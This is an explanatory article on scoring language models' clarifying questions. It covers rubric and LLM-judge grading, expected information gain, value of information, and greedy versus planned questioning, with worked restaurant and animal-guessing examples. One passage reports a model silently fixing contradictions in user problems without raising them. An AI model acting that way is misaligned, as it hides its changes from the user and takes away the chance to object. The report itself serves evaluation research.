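# Scoring the questions language models ask: information gain, value of information and their rivals

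## What is being measured when a question is called good?

Users often leave something out of their requests to language model assistants, and an assistant can ask a clarifying question to learn the missing part. People who build and test assistants need to tell good clarifying questions from bad ones so they can compare models, choose among candidate questions, or decide what to reward in training. Some have a reader grade the question. Others use information theory to calculate how much the assistant would learn from the answer, or carry out the user's task with the answer and look at the result. These methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

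### One request, three questions

Suppose a user writes: book a table for six of us on Friday night. The assistant needs more than that. The restaurant tool in *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025), a system of cooperating models for errands of this kind, has fields for price range (cheap, moderate or expensive), area (centre, north, south, east or west), food, day, time and number of people. The request fills in the day and the number, and hints at the time. The assistant could now ask any of these:

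- What kind of food would the group like?
- Which part of town would suit you: centre, north, south, east or west?
- Does anyone in the group use a wheelchair?

A reader with a marking sheet would probably like the first question, because it is short, clear and on the subject. But many groups have no preference, and if the reply is that anything would be fine, the assistant has learned almost nothing. The second question has five possible answers, so if the assistant has no idea of the area, any answer rules out four fifths of the possibilities. That doesn't improve the evening, though, for a user who would happily cross town. The answer to the third question will nearly always be "no", so on average the assistant learns little from it. But a "yes" rules out every restaurant up a flight of stairs, and choosing one of those would ruin the booking.

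Some necessary questions have nothing to do with what the user wants. In a transcript from *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday errands for AI agents, a user wants a table for six at noon, near the accessible pathway if possible. The assistant asks for the user's platform ID and for consent to a booking fee of about 50 yuan. Neither answer helps it choose a table, but it needs both to make the booking.

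### Grading the question by reading it

A rubric is a written list of qualities used to grade a question. When a language model is prompted to do the grading, researchers call it an LLM judge. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses both to grade clarifying questions for search engines. Its rubric has seven parts: whether the question seeks missing information that the system needs, whether it stays on topic, how specific it is, how useful it is, how clearly it is worded, how much needless technical material it brings in, and its overall quality. Three copies of GPT-4o, one prompted to be strict, one typical and one lenient, each give marks from 1 to 10, and the average is the score.

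A judge can assess most of these qualities from the question's wording, but to assess usefulness, the judge has to guess how much an answer would improve the system's final response. Siro and colleagues define usefulness separately because a question can be clear and on topic and still not be worth asking. Usefulness also tracked the judges' overall marks most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The overall mark therefore depends heavily on a guess about the answer's effect, which the other two families of scores try to calculate or measure.

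Some rubrics leave the judge less to guess. The judge in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) marks each question for relevance, clarity and brevity, and also compares the assistant's final restatement of the request with a hidden, complete version. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It takes well-posed problems in computational science, with facts removed or contradictions added by hand, and gives the judge a list of the changes to each problem. The judge then mostly has to match questions against the list, which is much easier than deciding whether a question is good. This only works when somebody knows what is missing, and nobody does when the user is real.

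### Beliefs, bits and twenty questions

Scores from information theory are easiest to explain with the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to name it after asking at most twenty questions, each of which must be answered truthfully with yes or no. If every question split the remaining objects in half, twenty answers would single out one object among 1,048,576. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have language models ask the questions. They add a third reply, "pass", for questions that neither yes nor no would fit, and they let the model stop and guess at any point.

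Each object still in play is a *hypothesis*, one possible value of whatever the asker does not know. A *belief* gives every hypothesis a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The belief before an answer is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_h p(h)\,\log_2 p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When $n$ hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, or two bits for four hypotheses and 8.66 bits for the 405 animals, places, foods and objects in Huang and colleagues' larger pool of candidates. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are uneven. For five equally likely parts of town it is 2.32 bits, but if the assistant assigns 80% to the centre and 5% to each of the others, it is 1.12 bits.

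A psychology paper on the game, *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, gives an example with fifteen animals, five of which fly. Before any question, the entropy is 3.91 bits. If the answer to "Can this animal fly?" is yes, five animals and 2.32 bits remain; if it is no, ten animals and 3.32 bits remain. A yes therefore reduces the entropy by about 1.6 bits and a no by about 0.6. The asker cannot know the answer in advance, so the usual score, *expected information gain*, averages over the possible answers. The change in entropy from the actual answer is the *realised* information gain.

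That example assumes that every animal either flies or does not, and that the answerer never slips. When answers are less tidy, Bayes' rule does the updating:

$$p(h \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(a \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The term $p(a \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting answer $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. The posterior is each prior multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that the results add up to one. Huang and colleagues set the likelihood at 0.98 for candidates that fit the answer, 0.02 for candidates that contradict it, and 0.50 for those where the right reply would be "pass". For example, the candidates might be four equally likely animals, including a shark, and the answer to "Does it lay eggs?" might be yes. The shark counts as a "pass" because some sharks lay eggs and others bear live young.

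| Animal | Prior | Likelihood of "yes" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.245 | 0.395 |
| Turtle | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.245 | 0.395 |
| Shark | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.202 |
| Dolphin | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.58, a realised gain of 0.42 bits. If the answer had completely ruled out the shark and the dolphin, the gain would have been 1 bit. Soft probabilities reduce the gain, but they also keep one wrong reply from permanently eliminating the right animal.

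For the restaurant, three price ranges and five areas make fifteen combinations, so an assistant that knows nothing about the user's wishes starts with 3.91 bits of uncertainty, the same as with the fifteen animals. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what the hypotheses are about or whether anyone cares which is true. The question about the area is worth 2.32 bits if all five areas are equally likely. The wheelchair question is worth 0.29 bits if one group in twenty includes a wheelchair user, so on bits alone the assistant should ask about the area first.

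Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They score a question by its *value of information*, which is how much asking it is expected to improve the result of the assistant's best action.

Open-ended requests raise a more basic difficulty because there is no list of hypotheses to start from. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's request, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. It then repeats this with a clarifying question and a simulated reply added, and selects the question that reduces entropy the most. This measures how far the models' answers converge, and they could converge on the wrong answer.

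### Trying the answer out

An outcome score is the difference between how well someone does the task with and without the answer, so it doesn't depend on beliefs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model on a reward of this kind, which credits a question if the user's reply moves a second, frozen model closer to the correct result.

In one of its examples, a user wants the operating loss carryforward from a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model that is only prompted asks for more context, the user rephrases the request, and the model gives the wrong figure, 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means, is told the end of 2019, and correctly answers 73,260. The example is hand-picked, so it shows how the score works but not how often the training helps. The vague question would also score low on most rubrics, but the outcome score doesn't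 depend on judging its wording.

The user in such tests is usually a *user simulator*, a language model that holds a hidden intent or profile and answers questions in a person's place. Somasekharan and colleagues' simulator sees the complete problem, may answer only from it, and tells the assistant to make a reasonable assumption about anything the problem leaves open. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a single model acts as both judge and user, and as user it reveals only what the assistant explicitly asked for. Without such a rule, a vague question would elicit the whole hidden request and appear to be an excellent question.

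Simulators tend to give away too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with people in customer-service conversations, where agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulators volunteered details early and tolerated the agents' mistakes. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect. These findings are compatible, because each reply may be one that some person might give, even if the replies as a whole are those of an unusually patient and forthcoming person. For scoring questions, this bias is a worse problem than incorrect replies, because a forthcoming user narrows the gap between a good question and a poor one.

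### What a score should do

There are five things to ask of any method for scoring questions.

1. It should predict success. Higher-scoring questions should lead to better results on the task, and the success has to come from asking, since a model may get many cases right without it.

2. It should agree with the people who have to answer. Agreement with an onlooker is weaker evidence. In a blinded comparison of 200 pairs by Huang and colleagues, one annotator sided with the information score 76.5% of the time, but the annotator's job was to say which question would narrow the candidates better, and nobody had to answer either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, finds that a good question must concern something that affects the task and also be one the user can realistically answer. People tire of questions, too. The prompt in *MAC* (2025), a system for dialogues such as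 restaurant booking, warns the assistant not to burden the user with repetitive ones.

3. It should hold for free-form questions. Games usually restrict the answers. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), which uses a version of Battleship, the answering player may say only yes or no, because otherwise the asker could simply request the coordinates of every ship. An assistant's user can reply with a paragraph.

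4. It should be affordable. To check their judges, Siro and colleagues had three paid workers rank every set of five questions. An outcome score needs another reply and another attempt at the task for each candidate question, which may be fine in a laboratory and too slow in a live conversation.

5. It should be hard to game. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), also on Battleship, shows what can happen when a program maximises expected information gain and nothing else. It favours questions such as: what is the size of the red ship, plus ten times the size of the blue one, plus a hundred times the size of the purple one? If the answer is 243, the red ship has size 3, the blue 4 and the purple 2. That is three questions packed into one, with an excellent score, and no human player would thank the program for it.

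### Three abilities in one number

The first test is harder to apply than it looks, because success at a task depends on more than the questions. The assistant has to choose what to ask, know when it has asked enough, and use the replies well. A final score doesn't separate these three abilities from one another or from guessing.

A model can get a respectable score by guessing, without asking anything useful. MediQ is a set of medical cases in which a model may question a patient before it picks a diagnosis or treatment. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, only the opening information and didn't let it ask questions. It was right in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the subset. With the full record, it was right in 86% to 91%. Within each subset, asking questions could therefore add between 22 and 28 percentage points.

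Somasekharan and colleagues measure the guessing directly. They count how often the final problem statement is correct, and how often it is correct *and* the model raised every planted fault with the user. On contradictory problems about partial differential equations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.5% on the first count and 0.0% on the second. It had repaired the contradictions without mentioning them, so a user who meant the other reading would have had no chance to object.

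Huang and colleagues separate asking from answering by also recording whether the facts a model has collected are enough to determine the answer, whatever answer it gives. They call this *final sufficiency*. In their logic puzzles, models that received all the missing facts answered correctly, so the failures came from not collecting them. Models often stopped asking too soon, and when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. A score that only ranks questions doesn't determine when to stop, because the best available question may still not be worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe the common remedy as asking until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. Their own assistant instead asks only when it expects a better result than it would get by acting at once, after accounting for the drawbacks of asking.

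Using the answers is another separate skill. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same dialogues from finished games of twenty questions and had them name the object. The stronger models did so more reliably. In its list of agent failures, *AppWorld-UL* separates agents that ask vague questions from those that get a correct and informative reply but then produce something that breaks the user's earlier requirements.

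A fair comparison of questions has to hold the answering model fixed, as *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* does with its frozen model. Even then, the score depends on both the question and the model, so a question that draws out a good reply gets no credit if the model cannot use that reply.

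## How is the expected information gain of a question calculated?

To calculate the expected information gain of a question, an assistant needs the probability of each hypothesis and the probability of each possible answer under each hypothesis. The measure does not depend on how well anyone does the task afterwards. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He took entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and added a prior belief about what the experimenter wants to learn. He had in mind experiments run to gain knowledge rather than to make a decision. A clarifying question fits this description if we treat the question as the experiment and the user's reply as the result.

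According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later made the measure part of a broader theory in a 1972 review. In that theory, the experimenter may maximise any kind of usefulness, and information is the natural choice when the aim is to learn. The theory is now a field, Bayesian experimental design, which Chaloner and Verdinelli reviewed in 1995. A newer review, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), describes expected information gain as the most common criterion and typically the one that performs best. The definition has hardly changed, and *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) uses it for experiments on computer models that take a lot of computation to run.

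### Two routes to the same number

The first route is the definition itself, the entropy of the belief minus the average entropy left after an answer:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(p(h)) - \sum_a p(a)\,H(p(h \mid a))$$

Here $p(a)$ is the overall probability of answer $a$, which is its likelihood under each hypothesis averaged over the prior. The second route starts from the answer instead. Take the entropy of the answer, and subtract the entropy the answer would still have if the asker already knew which hypothesis was true:

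$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(p(a)) - \sum_h p(h)\,H(p(a \mid h))$$

To see that these are equal, write out the logarithms in the first formula and collect them under one sum over every pair of hypothesis and answer:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \sum_{h,a} p(h,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid a)}{p(h)}$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(h \mid a)/p(h)$ equals $p(a \mid h)/p(a)$. Substituting the second fraction for the first and splitting the logarithm again gives the second formula. Information theorists call this quantity *mutual information*. It is symmetric, meaning that the answer provides as much information about the hypothesis as the hypothesis provides about the answer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the answer and the hypothesis are independent.

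Suppose a user is thinking of one of eight animals: a cow, a bat, an eagle, a penguin, a cobra, a tortoise, a salmon or an eel. All eight are equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. The table lists scores for five questions an assistant might ask.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy of the answer, given the animal | EIG | Average entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it warm-blooded? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
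| Is it the eagle? | 0.544 | 0 | 0.544 | 2.456 |
| Is it warm-blooded? (user is right 90% of the time) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 2.469 |
| What class of animal is it? | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Is the animal you are picturing facing left? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Four of the eight animals are warm-blooded, so either answer to the first question leaves four candidates and 2 bits of uncertainty. "Is it the eagle?" identifies the animal one time in eight. The other seven times it leaves seven candidates and 2.807 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is 2.456 bits. The class question divides the animals into two mammals, two birds, two reptiles and two fish, so any answer leaves two candidates and 1 bit.

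In the third row, the user gets the biology wrong one time in ten. By the first route, a "yes" raises each warm-blooded animal to 22.5% and lowers each of the others to 2.5%, which leaves 2.469 bits of entropy. A "no" does the same in reverse. By the second route, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the answer has 1 bit of entropy, but somebody who knew the animal would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Both routes give a gain of 0.531 bits, so that error rate removes almost half of the question's information gain.

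When the hypothesis fixes the answer, the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. A yes/no question can therefore gain at most 1 bit, and a question with $k$ possible answers at most $\log_2 k$ bits. The packed Battleship question, with its sum of three ship sizes, scores so well because it has a great many possible answers. Open questions benefit in the same way, provided the user can answer them.

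The choice of route matters more when there are many questions to score. The first route requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, so fifty questions with four answers each take two hundred updates. The second requires only the probabilities of the answers under the current belief. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the second route for a model with infinitely many parameters, where the entropy of the belief is not well defined but the entropy of a yes/no answer is easy to compute. Much of the work with language models also uses the second route, because a model's probabilities for a short reply are easier to obtain than its beliefs about everything a user might want.

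Information gain can also be read as an improvement in a forecast. Suppose the asker has to give a probability for each animal and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the right one. Before any question, the score is $\log_2 \tfrac18$, or −3. After a truthful answer about warm blood, it is $\log_2 \tfrac14$, or −2, an improvement of 1 bit. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from this reading, in which expected information gain is the value of an experiment to a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule, though few assistants do this kind of forecasting.

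### An uncertain answer can be worthless

It is easy to mistake an uncertain answer for an informative one, as the last row of the table shows. The assistant has no idea whether the imagined animal faces left, so the answer is as uncertain as a yes/no answer can be. But yes and no are equally likely whatever the animal is, so hearing the answer doesn't change the assistant's belief about which animal it is. An assistant that chose the question with the least predictable answer would rate this one equal to the crisp question about warm blood and well above "Is it the eagle?", which gains over half a bit.

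*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for choosing a language model's questions by expected information gain, gives a similar example from a game about famous people. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the asker knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.01 bits. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits and a gain of 0.80 bits. The numbers are illustrative, but the gains differ because someone who knows who the person is can say where they are from but can only guess which kind of metal they prefer.

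Houlsby and colleagues describe a good query as one where the overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis, taken alone, gives a confident prediction. These predictions conflict, so the answer shows which hypotheses were wrong. They trace a known failure of an older method, maximum entropy sampling, to leaving out the second term. That method picks the data point whose label is hardest to predict. This works in regression when the noise is the same everywhere, because the second term is then constant and doesn't change the ranking. In classification the noise varies, and the method can repeatedly pick points whose labels are close to random.

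The same confusion appears in work on language models. Intent-Sim, a 2023 method for deciding when a request needs clarifying, simulates what the user might have meant and measures the entropy of the model's responses over all those meanings. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) object that this entropy is the total uncertainty, although the method was meant to measure only the part that clarification would remove. If a user asks for a random number, for example, the responses vary widely, but no clarifying question would make them vary less.

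### Surprising answers

The realised gain can be far from the expected one. "Is it the eagle?" has an expected gain of 0.544 bits, but the realised gain is 3 bits if the user says yes and 0.193 bits if the user says no. A question that yielded a large gain may therefore still have been a poor choice. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) compares experiments by their expected information, not by the information in a particular result.

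Realised gain can also be negative. This can't happen when the eight animals are equally likely, because the entropy starts at its maximum. But suppose earlier hints have made the assistant 93% sure of the eagle, with 1% on each of the others. The entropy is now only 0.562 bits. The assistant asks whether the animal is the eagle.

| Answer | Probability | Entropy afterwards | Fall in entropy | Divergence from the prior |
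|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.93 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.105 |
| No | 0.07 | 2.807 | −2.245 | 3.837 |
| Average | | | 0.366 | 0.366 |

A "no" leaves the assistant far less certain than before, and scores −2.245 bits. Yet this is the answer that saved it from a mistake. The last column measures the same event differently, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$D = \sum_h p(h \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid a)}{p(h)}$$

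The divergence measures how far the belief moved in any direction, and is never negative. On this measure the "no" was worth far more than the "yes". Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, explain that the fall in entropy shows which belief is more concentrated but can be positive or negative, while the divergence shows that the belief changed but not whether the asker became more certain. Averaged over the answers, the two are always equal, as the bottom row shows, so an assistant can use either to choose a question in advance. The difference is large when grading a question after the reply or rewarding a model for asking it, and a reward based on the fall in entropy would punish the model for finding out that it was wrong.

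Two programs can still choose different questions in practice if they approximate the two quantities differently. Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared a selector based on expected information gain with one based on divergence in *CLARINET*, a system that helps people find half-remembered books. The divergence selector picked more yes/no questions and led to the right book more often. In exact arithmetic, the two would have picked the same questions, but one used a model's probabilities for each answer and the other used the similarity between answers. The experiment therefore compared two estimators and can't show that divergence is the better criterion.

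*The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2014) describes a case where the first two observations gave the wrong one of two models a probability of about 90%. Any single observation that supported the right model would have raised the entropy, so the standard criterion picked points close to those already sampled, where another observation would add little information. The paper proposes measuring the divergence of the prior from the posterior, instead of the posterior from the prior, which rewards any large change in belief. In its experiments, this method recovered faster from misleading early observations.

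The remedy does not carry over easily to a guessing game. The reversed divergence is infinite whenever an answer rules out a hypothesis that was still possible, so every question certain to eliminate some of the eight animals would get the same score. The ordinary criterion does sometimes favor testing a strong hunch. In the 93% example, asking about the eagle gains 0.366 bits and asking about warm blood gains 0.242, so the assistant would test its hunch. The trap seems to arise only when each observation is too weak to overturn the belief on its own.

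### What the belief leaves out

These calculations take the assistant's beliefs as given. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three versions of the criterion, each for a different thing a learner might want to know. He warned that all three assume the true hypothesis is on the learner's list, and thought this might be their main weakness. Suppose the user is thinking of a frog, but the assistant's list of eight equally likely animals doesn't include one. The assistant learns that the animal is not warm-blooded, is not a fish and has legs. Each answer halves the list, so after three questions the assistant has gained 3 bits, the most that three yes-or-no questions can provide, and is certain that the animal is a tortoise.

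The score also depends on which unknown the assistant is trying to learn. If the user's task depends only on whether the animal is warm-blooded, the starting entropy is 1 bit instead of 3. The expected information gain then falls from 2 bits to 1 for the class question, and from 0.544 bits to 0.138 for "Is it the eagle?" Rainforth and colleagues note that the unknown can be almost anything the model can simulate, including a future prediction, so the assistant's designer has to choose it.

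Whatever the asker believes beforehand, a user who is always right is at least as good a source as one who is right 90% of the time, because the asker could add random errors to the correct answers and make them equally unreliable. Ginebra builds on the general form of this idea, which David Blackwell developed in the 1950s. It holds that one experiment is at least as good as another for every purpose if its result can be used to imitate the other's. Most pairs of questions can't be ranked this way. "Is it the eagle?" has an expected information gain 0.013 bits higher than the error-prone question about warm blood, but someone who needs to know whether the animal is warm-blooded would do much better with the second question.

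### Criteria for numbers and for the worst case

When the unknowns are numbers, such as a user's budget and how long they will walk, statisticians often use criteria based on the size of the errors. The classical ones use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the unknown numbers change. The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. *D-optimality* minimises the determinant of the inverse, which corresponds to the volume of the region where the true values probably lie. *A-optimality* minimises the trace of the inverse, which is the sum of the variances.

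D-optimality and A-optimality can pick different questions. Suppose one question would leave a variance of 1 for the budget (in euros) and 9 for the walk (in minutes), while another would leave 4 for each, with the errors independent. D-optimality picks the first question because its variances have the smaller product, 9 against 16. A-optimality picks the second because its variances have the smaller sum, 8 against 10. If the walk is measured in hours instead, its variances shrink by a factor of 3,600, the sums become about 1 and 4, and both criteria pick the first question. Changing units never changes which question D-optimality picks. D-optimality also picks the same question as expected information gain when the belief is a bell curve and the answers depend linearly on the unknowns, with a fixed amount of noise.

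Rainforth and colleagues make the more basic objection that, outside simple linear models, the Fisher matrix depends on the true values of the unknowns, which are what the asker is trying to find out. The asker has to plug in a guess or average over a prior, and the method is then more or less Bayesian.

Worst-case criteria score a question by its least helpful answer instead of averaging over answers. A simple one minimises the largest number of candidates that any answer could leave. With eight equally likely animals, the question about warm blood leaves four at worst and the question about the eagle leaves seven. The ranking stays the same even when the assistant is 93% sure of the eagle, because the rule counts animals and ignores their probabilities. Ignoring them is wasteful if the assistant's belief is sound, but sensible if it might be badly wrong or if an opponent picked the animal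 to be hard to guess. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* develops a worst-case version of expected information gain.

### The question after this one

Expected information gain, as defined so far, scores one question and takes no account of what the asker could ask next. Choosing the top-scoring question each time is called *greedy* questioning. It can take more questions than necessary, even when every answer is truthful and the asker may ask anything. Suppose five animals remain, the eagle at 40% and four others at 15% each. The most even split separates the eagle and one other animal (55%) from the remaining three (45%). This gains 0.993 bits, against 0.971 for "Is it the eagle?" But the greedy asker then needs 2.3 questions on average to identify the animal, while an asker who starts with the eagle needs 2.2. A "no" about the eagle leaves four equally likely animals, and two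 more questions always identify the right one. The more even split leaves either three equally likely animals, which can't be divided evenly, or the eagle and one other animal, which take a whole question to tell apart even though the eagle is much more likely.

However, the better plan depends on the aim. If the aim were to gain as many bits as possible from only two questions, the greedy order would be better, with 1.87 bits against 1.57.

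The average of 2.2 questions is the lowest possible, and David Huffman's algorithm for compressing data finds a strategy that achieves it. The algorithm joins the two least likely candidates into one group, adds their probabilities, and repeats until a single group is left. The joins, taken in reverse order, give the yes/no questions to ask. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, give the standard result that no strategy can average fewer questions than the entropy $H$, while Huffman's always averages less than $H+1$. For the five animals, $H$ is 2.17. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) points out that a real game ends only when the asker names the object and hears "yes". Huffman's method doesn't require this, so the best strategy for the game can differ.

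Huffman's method may also require strange questions, because it can ask about any subset of the candidates, such as "Is it the cow, the eel or the cobra?" Dagan and colleagues asked how much worse an asker does with only simple questions. They put the candidates in a fixed order and allowed only "Does it come before this one?" and "Is it this one?" An asker who uses only the first kind, greedily choosing the most even split each time, needs at most $H+2$ questions on average. They then added a rule that if any candidate has a probability above 0.3, the asker asks about it directly. This lowers the bound to $H+1$, the same guarantee as Huffman's. In the five-animal example, an asker following this rule starts with "Is it the eagle?", which is the best first question.

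Matching Huffman's average exactly for every possible belief requires a much larger stock of questions, about $1.25^n$ for $n$ candidates. For the 405 candidates in Huang and colleagues' larger pool, that is a 40-digit number, while the two simple kinds total 809 questions. Using only the simple kinds adds at most one question on average, which seems worth accepting for a so much smaller stock.

Greedy questioning is optimal for some beliefs. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, recall that when every probability is a power of one half, the best strategy splits the probability exactly in half at each step. The eight equally likely animals are such a case, and three even splits always identify the right one.

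These guarantees require truthful answers and a free choice among at least the simple questions. Without them, greedy questioning can miss useful questions entirely. For example, a user might toss a coin to decide whether to answer everything truthfully or to lie every time. "Is it warm-blooded?" then gains no information about the animal, because the reply is as likely to be false as true. "Is two plus two four?" gains none either. Together the two questions gain 1 bit, because the second reveals whether the user is lying, but an asker who scores one question at a time would give each a zero.

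The example violates submodularity, which roughly means that asking one question never makes a later one more valuable. Where this property holds, greedy choices are provably not far from the best plan. Kulick and colleagues prove that the expected entropy of the belief lacks it in general. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the exact best set of queries is intractable (NP-hard), but they cite results in which greedy selection comes close to optimal. The example of the lying user shows that those results can't cover every case.

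Planning ahead by brute force quickly becomes impractical. With fifty candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking three questions ahead means examining a million sequences of questions and answers. Rainforth and colleagues describe an alternative called deep adaptive design, which uses simulated experiments to train a neural network to choose each step from the results so far. The network is trained to maximize the total information gained by the end. In the studies they review, it chose better experiments than greedy selection did. They attribute this partly to planning and partly to avoiding the approximate belief updates that the greedy methods needed at every step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

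## Why can a less informative question be worth more?

Expected information gain counts everything an assistant learns, including things it has no use for. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined a score that counts only what improves a decision, and Ronald Howard took the idea further in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Each action gets a *utility* under each hypothesis, a number for how good the result would be. As van Rooy explains in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, a paper on the usefulness of questions in ordinary language, the *value of information* is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now:

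$$\mathrm{VoI} = \sum_a p(a)\,\max_d \sum_h p(h \mid a)\,U(d,h) \;-\; \max_d \sum_h p(h)\,U(d,h)$$

Here $d$ is an action, $U(d,h)$ is its utility if hypothesis $h$ is true, and $a$ is still an answer.

### A nut allergy and two cuisines

Suppose the assistant is booking a table for six, and the usual restaurant cooks with a lot of nuts. There is a 10% chance somebody in the group has a nut allergy. A second restaurant is nut-free but slightly dull.

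| Restaurant | Utility without an allergy (90%) | Utility with an allergy (10%) | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Nut-free | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the assistant has to act now, it should book the nut-free restaurant, for a utility of 8. If it asks about allergies first, there is a 90% chance that the answer is "no" and it books the usual place, for a utility of 10. Otherwise it books the nut-free one, for a utility of 8. Asking first therefore gives an average utility of 9.8, so the question is worth 1.8. The question yields only 0.469 bits of information because the answer is so often "no".

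Now suppose the group is equally likely to prefer Thai or Italian food, and each restaurant serves both equally well. Asking which they prefer yields a full bit of information, more than twice as much as the allergy question, but is worth nothing because the assistant would book the same table either way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a method for training assistants to ask useful questions, give a similar example of choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the user likes may reveal more about the user, but only asking when they must arrive helps to choose a flight.

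Changing the probability of an allergy separates the two scores further.

| Chance of an allergy | Utility of acting now | Utility of asking first | Value of information | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.98 | 1.08 | 0.081 |
| 2% | 8 | 9.96 | 1.96 | 0.141 |
| 10% | 8 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Asking about the allergy yields the most information when the probability of an allergy is 50%, because the answer is then most uncertain. The question is most valuable at about 1.8%, where the two restaurants have the same expected utility. A question can therefore be most useful when its answer is nearly certain, if the choice that depends on it is close.

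Value also rises with the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments in which a correct guess has a utility of 1 in an animal game and 10 in a medical diagnosis. If the beliefs were the same in both, a question would provide the same number of bits but be worth ten times as much in the diagnosis.

### Unreliable answers and the cost of asking

A truthful answer about the allergy settles everything that matters to this booking. The question's value, 1.8, is therefore the value of *perfect information*, and no question can be worth more here. Most answers give only partial information. *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) works through an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer's book. A risky action gains 350 with a probability of 20% and otherwise loses 100, while the safe action gains nothing. Perfect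 information is worth 70, but an experiment that only shifts the odds is worth about 25. Six times in ten, the result makes the risky action look worse, so the decision maker takes the safe action, as they would have done without the experiment. Ponssard adds that if utility is proportional to money, the value of an experiment is the most anyone should pay for it.

Slightly unreliable answers can reduce a question's value much more than the information it provides. Suppose the user never invents an allergy but forgets a real one a tenth of the time. The question still provides 0.39 bits, but its value drops from 1.8 to 0.72. If the user forgets a fifth of the time, it provides 0.33 bits and is worth nothing. After a "no", the chance of an allergy is still 2.2%, and the usual restaurant is the better choice only when that chance is below 1.8%, so the assistant would book the nut-free place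 whatever the user said.

That last result shows how looking only one question ahead can mislead. Suppose the assistant could ask two such people, who forget independently. Each question is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 1.37, because two replies of "no" bring the chance of an allergy down to 0.4%. An assistant that values one question at a time would ask neither person, while one that maximised information would ask at least the first.

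All these values are gross, because they leave out the user's time and patience. If answering the allergy question takes time and patience worth 0.5, its net value is 1.3 and the assistant should ask it. If answering takes 2, the net value is −0.2 and the assistant should book the nut-free restaurant without asking. Dong and colleagues have the assistant ask the question with the highest net value, and act once no question has a positive one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the expected result after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. This doesn't change the ranking of questions, but their figures aren't comparable with those of Dong and colleagues.

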